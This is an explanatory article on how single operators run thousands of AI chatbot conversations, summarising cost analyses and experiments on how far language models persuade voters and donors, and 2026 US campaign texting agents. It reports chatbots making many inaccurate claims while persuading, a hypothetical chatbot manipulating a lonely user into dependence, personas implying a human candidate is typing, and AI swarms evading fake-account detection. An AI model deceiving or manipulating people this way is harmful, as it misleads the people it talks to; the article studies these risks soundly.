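# Influence and manipulation when one operator runs many AI conversations at once

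## How one operator runs thousands of AI conversations

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can hold text conversations with many people at the same time. Political campaigns use them to text voters, companies sell them as assistants and companions, and swindlers and covert propagandists use them behind false names. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the instructions for a group of conversations and chooses which people the AI talks to. A session is one continuous conversation between the AI and one person. An operator's influence depends on how much each session sways the person in it and on the operator's reach, which is the number of people who take part in a session. People who never answer the operator's messages don't count towards its reach.

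### From one set of instructions to many sessions

The operator first writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the person chatting usually never sees. A campaign's prompt might contain the candidate's positions and an instruction to end by asking for a donation. The prompt also sets the persona, meaning the character, name or life story that the AI presents. Everyone talks to the same model. Each time someone sends a message, the operator's software combines the system prompt, any stored notes about that person, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text, and the model generates a reply to it. Across ten thousand sessions, these texts all start with the same system prompt and differ only in what follows it.

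IONCandidate, a product for American campaigns, combines all the parts of such a system. The texting company Subtext and the AI firm aKillion announced it in June 2026. When a voter texts the campaign, an AI persona replies at once by SMS in the candidate's own voice, drawing on the campaign's platform, the candidate's voting record and approved messaging. The software passes delicate conversations to a member of staff. It adds every exchange to the voter's entry in the voter file, the campaign's database of voters. The entry can serve as a memory of that person, and all the entries together form a log that the campaign uses to sort voters by what they said instead of by demographic group.

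That is a vendor's description of its own product, but reporters found similar systems elsewhere. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described agents that hold thousands of conversations in a day and record what voters care about. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* reported in July 2026 that campaigns use such records to shape later messages.

A company with a popular chatbot needs no contact list because its users come to it, but a political campaign has to contact voters first. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, a Democratic-aligned group, Defend Our Courts, hired the start-up Convos to message more than a million voters, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the group targeted people it had identified as undecided. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist,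 told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the recipient answers. Convos's co-founder Tom Carroll told KSL that anyone who had received a text could write back at any point in the campaign and get an immediate answer.

### What a conversation costs

The older way of doing this is the phone bank. Paid staff or volunteers ring voters from a list and follow a script, one call at a time, so twice as many conversations take twice as many hours. Quality varies too. Earlier field experiments had found that volunteers' calls raised turnout while paid calls did nothing, and Nickerson (2007), in *Quality Is Job One*, put the difference down to how well callers made the calls, including their pace and how far they engaged with the person on the line. His evidence was a randomised experiment with over 100,000 subjects. Mass texting later made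 the sending easy but not the answering. Carroll, in *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*, argued that campaigns had planned for outgoing volume and were still learning to manage what came back. (He sells the remedy.)

Holding many conversations has a fixed cost, which the operator pays once, and a marginal cost, which each additional conversation adds. A phone bank's costs are mostly marginal, but most of the cost of AI conversations is fixed and comes from writing and testing the prompt, connecting the channel, and loading the contact list.

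Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared the cost of having people and language models write propaganda posts for social media. A writer who earns *w* an hour and produces *L* posts an hour costs *w/L* per post. Musser used reported pay and quotas at Russian troll farms to estimate that this averages $0.44, compared with about $0.01 for a model at 2023 prices. A model that costs *FC* to set up and *IC* per post recovers its set-up cost after *FC / (w/L − IC)* posts, or about 23,000 posts if set-up costs $10,000.

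Musser doubted that most propagandists would run a model without human checks, so he also modelled a reviewer. If the reviewer gets through posts α times as fast as a writer could write them, and a share *p* of the model's drafts is usable, each usable post costs *(w/(αL) + IC) / p*. With α at 5 and half the drafts usable, that is roughly $0.20, less than half the price of a human-written post, but about nine-tenths of it is still wages.

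Live conversation leaves hardly any time for a person to review each reply. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and skilled people argue with members of the public by text. The AI sent replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while elite competitive debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. An operator who had someone read each reply before it went out would have to pay that person by the hour, so only operators who send replies unread get the full saving. Professional fundraisers in the same research earned £140 an hour, far above an ordinary call-centre wage, and at that rate a ten-minute conversation costs about £23 in pay.

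For AI, the comparable figure is around $0.05 per conversation, which is what Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) paid to run the model in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Recruiting people cost far more. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations, which brought the total cost to $3.68 per conversation. The total was about $2.39 on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, so running the model made up one or two per cent of the cost in both cases.

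Chen and colleagues also estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. This comparison is fragile because they assumed that an advertisement has only 1% of the effect in the real world that it has in a survey, and they applied no discount to the chatbot. The 1% was the lowest figure any of their 12 experts gave, and the median was 14%. Using the median lowers the advertising cost to about $7 per persuaded voter. The five-cent finding is more reliable, and it suggests that holding a conversation now costs almost nothing, although getting people to talk is still a significant expense.

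### What central control adds

The low cost of AI conversation matters more when one operator runs thousands of chats than when a thousand people each run a few, because the operator can give every session the same aim and change it in one place. The software sends the system prompt to the model again for every reply, so an edit at noon governs the next reply in every open session. To make the same change, a phone-bank manager would have to brief each caller again.

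Mistakes in a prompt spread the same way, reaching everyone the operator contacts, whereas a careless human caller affects only the people on one evening's list. Nathan Rifkin, whose company provides texting tools to progressive campaigns, warned NPR that people can lead chatbots into saying "some pretty horrific things", and that this could end badly if the chatbot is speaking in a candidate's voice.

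The operator can also use the pooled log to find patterns that no single caller could notice. Suppose an operator sends one opening line to 10,000 people and a slightly different one to another 10,000, and 5% answer the first while 6% answer the second. The gap is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the operator can switch everyone to the better line that afternoon. A volunteer who makes 40 calls a night would never see a difference of one in a hundred. The same method, which marketers already use, works on any outcome in the log, such as donations or changes of mind. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) projects that networks of AI agents may run millions of such small tests and spread the winning variants faster than any human team.

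Rivals and reporters can watch a television advertisement and answer it, but AI conversations are private and each one is different. Wisconsin Public Radio could quote the Wisconsin assistant's opening text because somebody shared it with the station. Only people with access to the logs can compare the thousands of conversations that followed. An operator could stress tax cuts to one voter and new spending to another, and neither would have any reason to suspect it. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point out that the vast majority of exchanges between people and AI systems go unreviewed by humans, and they take this as a reason for precaution.

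Variety may also help covert operators avoid detection. Platforms catch networks of fake accounts largely by spotting accounts that behave too much alike. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI accounts with a shared goal and varied wording could evade such detectors and produce synthetic consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree. They describe a "swarm" that remembers, adapts and coordinates with minimal human oversight. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) more cautiously reports that the components of such a swarm, such as memory and consistent personas, are already emerging, but that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous networks in wide use.

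Most operators depend on someone else's model. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that when both sides of a contest use the same few AI systems, their developers gain leverage over both sides, because they can decide which positions the models will argue for.

### Persuasion and manipulation

None of this is sinister in itself. A charity can use the same tools to answer donors' questions at any hour that a fraudster uses to deceive people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for changing people's minds with reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation works by deception, by hiding its purpose, or by exploiting a weakness in how someone decides. El-Sayed and colleagues draw a similar line but call the first "rational persuasion" and use "persuasion" for both. On their definition, an AI's output is manipulative if it is likely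 to shape what people believe or do, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making.

A chatbot that argues for the train over the car can stress speed to a traveller in a hurry and emissions to one who worries about the climate. El-Sayed and colleagues count this as persuasion, since each traveller gets a relevant reason and can turn it down. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of manipulation, in which a user writes that they feel alone and have no one to talk to. The chatbot, which has a hidden incentive to increase dependence, offers to be the one place the user comes to and mentions that it knows the user is introverted.

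Both chatbots tailor what they say. El-Sayed and colleagues accordingly rank personalisation lowest of six mechanisms by risk of harm, but warn that it makes other tactics more effective, such as fearmongering aimed at someone the operator knows to be anxious. Deception, which includes any pretence that the AI is human, ranks highest, together with tactics such as threats and gaslighting. Human-like manner, rapport and the arrangement of choices rank in between. They admit that the ordering "is not an exact science".

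They also concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. The problem is less obvious with a campaign's chatbot, whose statements may all be true but may all come from the candidate's own material. El-Sayed and colleagues list selective presentation of facts among the ways to alter someone's choices, but their definition doesn't specify how much omission is too much, and every advocate selects facts.

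Researchers disagree more sharply about whether manipulation must be covert. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. The philosopher Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples to the claim that manipulation must be covert, and the three-part definition above does not require it. An openly labelled campaign bot that frightens an anxious voter with exaggerated dangers is manipulative under the three-part definition, but arguably not under Smith and Eslami's, because the voter can see its aim. A bot that offers only sound reasons but conceals its sponsor's aim is manipulative under Smith and Eslami's definition, but harder to classify under the three-part one. Shen and colleagues avoid the choice by treating hiddenness, exploited vulnerability and personal targeting as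 marks of manipulation that need not all be present.

Secrecy is a more practical test than exploitation when an operator runs thousands of sessions. An investigator can check for secrecy by comparing the system prompt with what users learned about it, whereas finding exploitation means reading the conversations. But the prompt will not always reveal a slant, because, as Smith and colleagues note, a model can also pick one up in training without anyone instructing it to steer users.

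### Four kinds of operator

Operators differ in who starts the conversation and in what the other person knows about the speaker.

| Operator | Who usually starts | What the person knows |
|---|---|---|
| Open campaigners, such as candidates and charities | The operator, often by text message | Which cause is speaking, and sometimes that it is an AI |
| Covert influence operators | The operator's accounts, by posting or replying online | Neither: the accounts pose as ordinary people |
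| Scammers | The operator, with an unexpected message | Neither: the persona is a false friend, lover or adviser |
| Companies that run consumer chatbots | The user | That it is an AI and whose it is, but seldom what its instructions contain |

An operator who has to start the conversations must pay to reach people, through advertisements, contact lists or accounts that platforms keep deleting. Covert operators and scammers once also needed people to type the messages, a limit that Hackenburg and colleagues expect persuasive AI to ease. With consumer chatbots, users start the conversations, and hundreds of millions of people do so every week.

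The first row of the table simplifies its cases. The Wisconsin assistant introduced itself as a virtual assistant, and Convos encourages its clients to do so, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. But a persona that answers in the candidate's own voice may leave a voter believing that the candidate is typing. If so, an otherwise open campaign is misrepresenting identity, which El-Sayed and colleagues class with the most harmful mechanisms. Users of a consumer chatbot know whose product it is, but they cannot easily find out whether the company has instructed it to sell something, collect personal details or keep the conversation going.

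## How far a single AI conversation moves people

Researchers measure the effect of a conversation by asking people before and after it how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Because answers also change for other reasons, researchers randomly assign some people to a control group, which spends the time on something that isn't meant to persuade, such as chatting with an AI about an unpolitical topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average agreement at the end. If people who debated a chatbot average 62 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 12 points.

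An average shift of 12 points could mean that everyone moved 12 points, or that one person in five moved 60 and the rest didn't move. It also doesn't show how many people changed sides, since someone who goes from 98 to 86 probably still votes the same way. Some researchers therefore count the people who end up on the other side of the question. Their results are percentages of people, which can't be compared directly with points on the scale.

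### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest set of experiments is in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which *Science* published in December 2025 with "AI" spelled out in the title. Adults in the UK chatted with one of 19 language models, which argued for a fixed position on one of 707 political issues. The paper gives its sample as 76,977, but this seems to count some people more than once, since a summary of the published version gives 42,357 participants. People earned a flat fee after two exchanges and could then leave, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

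Some participants only read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which moved them by six to seven points. Conversation moved people about three points further with GPT-4o (a 41% gain, according to Hackenburg and colleagues) and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5 (52%). A nine-minute chat contains far more argument than a 200-word message, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the back-and-forth and how much from the extra material.

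Bigger models persuade better, though not by much. The persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used for a model's initial training, which is the usual measure of size. The best models of spring 2025 had an effect of about 10.6 points, so the fitted line predicts 12.2 points for a model with ten times their computation and 13.8 for one with a hundred times. Among the models that large companies had fine-tuned themselves, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable trend with size.

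Post-training, which is further training of a completed base model towards some goal such as being helpful, seems to matter more than scale. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, while its August 2024 version, apparently the same size, moved them by 8.6. In a direct test, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, slightly more than the trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, both of which outsiders believe to be considerably larger.

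Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways to make models argue more persuasively about British politics, which presumably wasn't OpenAI's aim with GPT-4o. First, they trained models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive dialogues from an earlier round. This increased persuasion by a quarter of a point, which could have been chance. Second, they trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's view. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted shift.

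Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. The judge, which chooses among a model's draft replies, added 2.3 points to a base of 7.3 on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average, possibly because their drafts were so alike that the judge had little to choose from. With the judge, Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. An operator could run such a system outside any large company's safeguards. Getting the training data would be harder, because the judge learned from people who reported their opinions before and after talking, and ordinary logs of campaign texts don't include those measurements.

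Changing the system prompt is much easier. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible with prompts based on theories of persuasion, such as storytelling or "moral reframing", which means arguing from the listener's own values. The most persuasive prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the bare instruction. Moral reframing did worse than the bare instruction, as did deep canvassing, a technique that human campaigners have used successfully door to door.

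Personalisation did surprisingly little. The researchers gave models the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, trained models on data that included nine facts such as age and party, and built a judge that used all of this. The gain averaged 0.43 points across the three methods, and no method in any study gained more than one. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, explain that tailoring works only if different groups respond differently to the same message. They note that researchers dispute how far this happens, though they think most scholars accept the power of tailoring. A gain of under half a point suggests that the differences are small in political argument. Adapting to people may still be useful, because even a chatbot with no background information answers each objection, and these tests measured only what a profile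 adds to that.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an operator using the best combination of model, prompt, post-training and personal data could move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed.

### More claims, and more false ones

The most persuasive conversations also contained the most checkable factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count 466,769 such claims, and professional fact-checkers validated its counts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but it is very uncertain (with a range from 0.09 to 0.99) and rests on only eight prompts. The same pattern appeared elsewhere in the data, where the judge picked replies that contained more facts even though it had never been instructed to favour them.

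Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Over all models and conditions, an AI fact-checker with web search rated 81% of claims as more true than false, and its scores agreed well with those of human professionals. The March 2025 GPT-4o scored 62% with the facts-and-evidence prompt and 78% with other prompts. The facts-and-evidence prompt also lowered GPT-4.5's score, from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The judge made open-weight models more persuasive but about two percentage points less accurate, while training on successful dialogues improved accuracy by nearly five points without making the models more persuasive. In the combinations that Hackenburg and colleagues selected for maximum persuasion, chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

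The models' false claims do not seem to be what made them persuasive. David Rand, an author of the paper, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". When the researchers instructed one Llama model to make things up, it persuaded no better than before. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The stronger evidence is that, after controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no extra persuasion from a larger number of false ones in any of their data. The falsehoods look like a by-product of demanding more material from the models.

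### Voters, candidates and campaign advertisements

People may hold many of their policy views loosely, so their views of a presidential candidate are a harder test of persuasion. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested these in a *Nature* article published on the same day as the *Science* paper. In late August and early September 2024, they had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Participants first rated the candidates and wrote down their reasons. The researchers gave these reasons to the chatbot, and participants then chatted with it for about six minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. Science in Poland reported that the researchers had instructed the model to stay positive, respectful and factual,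 and to build rapport.

Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to the chatbot that supported her, while likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, where the team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections, opposition supporters shifted by up to about ten points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP. Scientific American noted that the largest shift of all came in a group of 500 people. That matches the size of the group who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, which fewer people would have made up their minds about. Rand, who also worked on this study, called the American result "not a huge effect".

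Accuracy suffered here too, and the chatbots that argued for Trump made more false statements than those that argued for Harris. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that this happened even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. An honest operator can evidently spread errors if the model has more information about one side's case than the other's.

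The American shifts were roughly four times as large as those in earlier experiments with video advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, according to Polskie Radio. This comparison is between different groups of people in different years. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) objected to it for that reason in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and ran a test in which people from the same pool either watched an advertisement or talked to an AI.

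The measure was the share of people who supported a policy. An advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with four AI models raised it by an average of 20.3 points. That is one and a half times the advertisement's effect, far less than four times. The conversations also required much more of people, with a median of seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, so the advertisement may well have raised support more per minute.

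Their other topic was a higher minimum wage, which the chatbots opposed. The video for this topic failed to load, so Chen and colleagues used a result from their own earlier experiment, in which the advertisement had an effect of 9.7 percentage points. They then reweighted the old sample to resemble the new one, which reduced the effect to 5.9 points. The AI's effect was 13.6 points, larger than either figure, but the reweighting roughly doubled its lead.

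In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models, which now argued against whatever each participant believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the most minds (18.7 percentage points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). All four were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models are better at making that case or the conservatives who take online surveys are unusually open to it.

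### AI against people who argue for a living

Unlike an advertisement, a good human persuader can answer back. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in the contest that was the source of the typing speeds in the previous section. They collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 members of the public between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of the four studies, the persuaders argued for positions on ten British policy questions. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using the facts-and-evidence prompt from the earlier work.

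| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people from a survey website | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
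| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions and chose the ten issues themselves, and the best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000, but these advantages made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two studies. The largest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, four points less than the AI's. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the human groups.

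The rules of the contest probably disadvantaged the human persuaders somewhat. The software blocked copying and pasting and kept them from typing while they waited for a reply, so they couldn't use prepared answers. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they got no practice in the chat window. They were also talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a friend or a family doctor might do much better, and that voice or face-to-face conversation could favour people more than text does.

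The fourth study measured donations instead of opinions. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The researchers compared Claude Opus 4.6 with eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They instructed the AI to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

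This result matters because earlier work had found that conversations which change opinions don't necessarily change behaviour. But the pound was a windfall that the participant had held for a few minutes, and the study did not test whether anyone would agree to a monthly direct debit, which is a different kind of decision.

### Why the AI won

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI won by saying more. To test this, in their second study they had some participants talk to an AI that had to write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Models follow word limits loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day. If *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of conversations already collected, the new limit was *(E − pM) / (1 − p)*. For example, if the target was 51 words and a model had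 averaged 60 by the halfway point, its limit for the remaining conversations would be 42.

The slowed AI lost 4.2 points of its persuasive effect, which left it about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Participants talked to it for as many turns as they did to the fast version, so longer conversations don't explain the fast version's advantage. Their ratings of the slowed AI's arguments and of how much they had learned were each about 12 points lower. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by about half as much, and participants found the slowed AI more human.

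It also made far fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation against 37. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in average effect. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no remaining difference between AI and people. The coaching results are also consistent with this explanation. After the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, they made 54% more claims per conversation. That was only about 1.6 extra claims, and their gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

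The experiment shows that some aspect of length and speed matters. The link between the number of claims and persuasion is a correlation between group averages, and it doesn't explain why more claims would help. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to contain an argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

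Chen and colleagues, however, reused the facts-and-evidence prompt and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. They also had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies, and the use of sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people moved. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to ring a state representative, had the strongest link, but a chatbot may suggest a phone call because somebody already sounds persuaded. The finding about sources and numbers is also limited, because the AI rated the use of evidence from 1 to 5 instead of counting claims. GPT-5's drop is stronger evidence because the study assigned prompts to participants at random. At the least, telling a model to use more facts no longer makes every model more persuasive.

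In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Participants also felt they had learned just as much when the claims were false. This complicates the distinction between persuasion and manipulation, because a typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, or one every 23 seconds, and nobody can check them that fast. Even if the operator conceals nothing, the person has to take most of the claims on trust.

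### What remains months later

Much of the effect wears off. A month after the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the shift GPT-4o had caused remained. Lin and Czarnek's team found that about a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a referee's report in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted all participants, and 2,782 people from the three opinion studies answered the questions again, a median of ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation study, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus about four and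 a half months later, and those who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser were no more generous than the control group.

Two points after ten months is a small effect, but politeness towards the researchers is unlikely to explain it, since that would hardly last so long. Hackenburg and colleagues had half expected the AI's effect to fade faster than the humans', on the theory that people who have no time to weigh an argument don't hold on to its conclusion, but it did not. The decay makes timing important for a campaign, because a conversation in the last week before an election has as much effect as several in the spring. These experiments can't show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, a question that matters most for companies whose users come back every day.

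### Studies that found less

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no advantage for AI over human persuaders across seven studies with 17,422 participants. The combined difference, measured as Hedges' *g*, was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' *g* divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual scores and corrects for small samples. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 30 points on the 100-point scale, AI would lead by about half a point, or about three points at the top of the range. AI's lead of 8.2 points over ordinary people is well outside that range.

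The age of the models explains part of the difference. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the models in those studies range from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. The format probably matters more. Seven of their 12 comparisons set one written message against another. A person writing a leaflet has time to look things up, so the AI's speed gives it no advantage. The slowed-down AI in the later contest also did no better than a well-prepared human. If the AI's advantage comes from speed and volume, we would expect it to roughly match people in single written messages and clearly beat them in live chat.

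Hölbling and colleagues found some evidence that live conversation favours AI more than single messages do. The difference was about half a standard deviation when they analysed format, topic and model together. But they caution against relying on this analysis, which estimates six parameters from only 12 results. It also ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4, which suggests that its estimates are unreliable.

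*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) is harder to reconcile with the *Science* results. In May 2024, GPT-4 tried to persuade about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom. Participants read a general message, read one that GPT-4 had tailored to them, or had a six-turn conversation with it. The conversation was either a direct argument or a "motivational interview" that drew out participants' own reasons for changing their minds. Most of these approaches moved people by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation did noticeably better than the general message, and the motivational interview often did worst.

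The two teams barely disagree on tailoring. The *Science* experiments put the benefit of personalisation at less than half a point, which is too small for Argyle and colleagues to have detected reliably, since their study could only do so for differences of about 1.5 points or more.

A three-point gain from conversation, however, should have shown up. The most likely explanation for its absence is what the conversations contained. Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of engaging with an argument, so they checked that GPT-4 made much the same core arguments in every format. If conversation works mainly by giving people more material, holding the arguments constant will remove most of the benefit. Their sessions were also short, a few minutes at most, while those in the *Science* experiments averaged nine. If this explanation is right, we would expect the motivational interview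 to fail, because it supplied no new information. Nobody has tested the explanation directly by varying the amount of material and the format separately with the same model.

A more basic limit on applying these results to an election is that the people in all these experiments had signed up for a study, usually for pay. One of the *Nature* referees pointed out that somebody who chooses to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than the average voter. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics, found that people resist an AI they believe to be partisan, and a campaign's chatbot is partisan by definition. Even a chatbot that moves people by 13 points in 14 minutes also has no effect on voters who delete its first text, and Hackenburg and colleagues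 add that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how strongly they persuade each person.

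## AI texting agents in the 2026 US midterm campaigns

In 2026, American campaigns tried AI conversation on voters who had not been paid to take part. Reporters have described texting products from Convos, aKillion and Vector Political. Josh Justice, head of the texting company Peerly, says in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that campaigns turned to texting in 2020, as landlines died out and people grew suspicious of strangers at the door. He expects every House and Senate campaign to send texts in 2026.

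### How the products work

Campaigns & Elections reports that a new Convos client supplies the candidate's biography, platform, policies and events, which the company loads into an AI agent. Voters first get a short "starter text" with a sentence, an introduction and a question, because co-founder Tom Carroll thinks the era of the long political text is over. He told NPR that once a voter answers, the agent responds within 30 seconds and in any language.

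Carroll presents the approved material as a safeguard. In Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), he said that his software, unlike ChatGPT and Gemini, relies solely on the client's data. Deseret News (2026) described models trained entirely on a candidate's website, past remarks or talking points. But a website holds far too little text to teach a model to write. The agent almost certainly runs on a general language model that receives the client's documents along with its instructions, which is how CBS News describes these products. Such a model can still misread a document or fill a gap with something it learned elsewhere. Convos therefore adds "multiple validation checks", according to Tech Talks Daily (2026), a podcast that interviewed Carroll.

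According to a promotional notice in MFStrategies' *The Impact*, from when Convos was still called PubSent, the software also tags every reply for sentiment, topic and level of support, and shows the campaign who needs a call from a human. If a voter writes that she likes the candidate but fears for the local hospital, the software might record her as friendly, undecided and interested in health care. The campaign could then text her about health care in the last week before the election.

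aKillion's IONCandidate, which answers in the candidate's own voice, does similar tagging, and the company's chief executive, Aaron Sheeks, claims that campaigns can "collect real polling data automatically" this way. That goes too far. Pollsters try to make their samples resemble the electorate, whereas people who answer a campaign's text have selected themselves, and they may be unusually keen, angry or bored. The records are better evidence about the individuals in them than about voters in general.

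### Who used them and what voters were told

Nobody knows how many campaigns used AI agents. Carroll told NPR that Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached roughly half that number by July. The vendors say their clients dislike publicity. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, attributed this partly to candidates guarding their "secret sauce" and partly to uncertainty about how the public will react.

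Experts told NPR that Republicans have adopted AI faster than Democrats. Republican strategist Eric Wilson suggested that the main political complaints about AI, which concern its environmental footprint and its effect on jobs and unions, matter more on the left. But the two users that reporters covered most closely were a Democratic candidate and a Democratic-aligned group, so the known cases are probably unrepresentative.

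The candidate was Ace Parsi, who ran for Congress in West Virginia against the Republican Riley Moore. Parsi told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI", and he had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lack local support. He said that choosing to use chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He was persuaded because his campaign put so much weight on making people "feel seen and listened to", and he saw the chatbots as another tool for that. They also let a campaign talk to far more voters than its staff and volunteers can reach, which presumably appeals to a Democrat in a heavily Republican state. However, what a voter tells a chatbot about her problems reaches the candidate only if somebody on the campaign reads the log.

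Defend Our Courts supported the liberal judge Chris Taylor in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in the spring. Its co-founder Joe Bachman turned to Convos after seeing that most residents still hadn't settled on a candidate less than two months before the election. One of the texts asked whether the voter had questions about Taylor's record "and why it matters", and continued, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". A careful reader could work out from this that a machine was writing and that it favoured Taylor. The group said the purpose was to help voters make "an informed decision", but left out that it had picked undecided voters and wanted them to choose Taylor. Taylor's campaign said that it could not control outside groups and that voters should examine the candidates independently.

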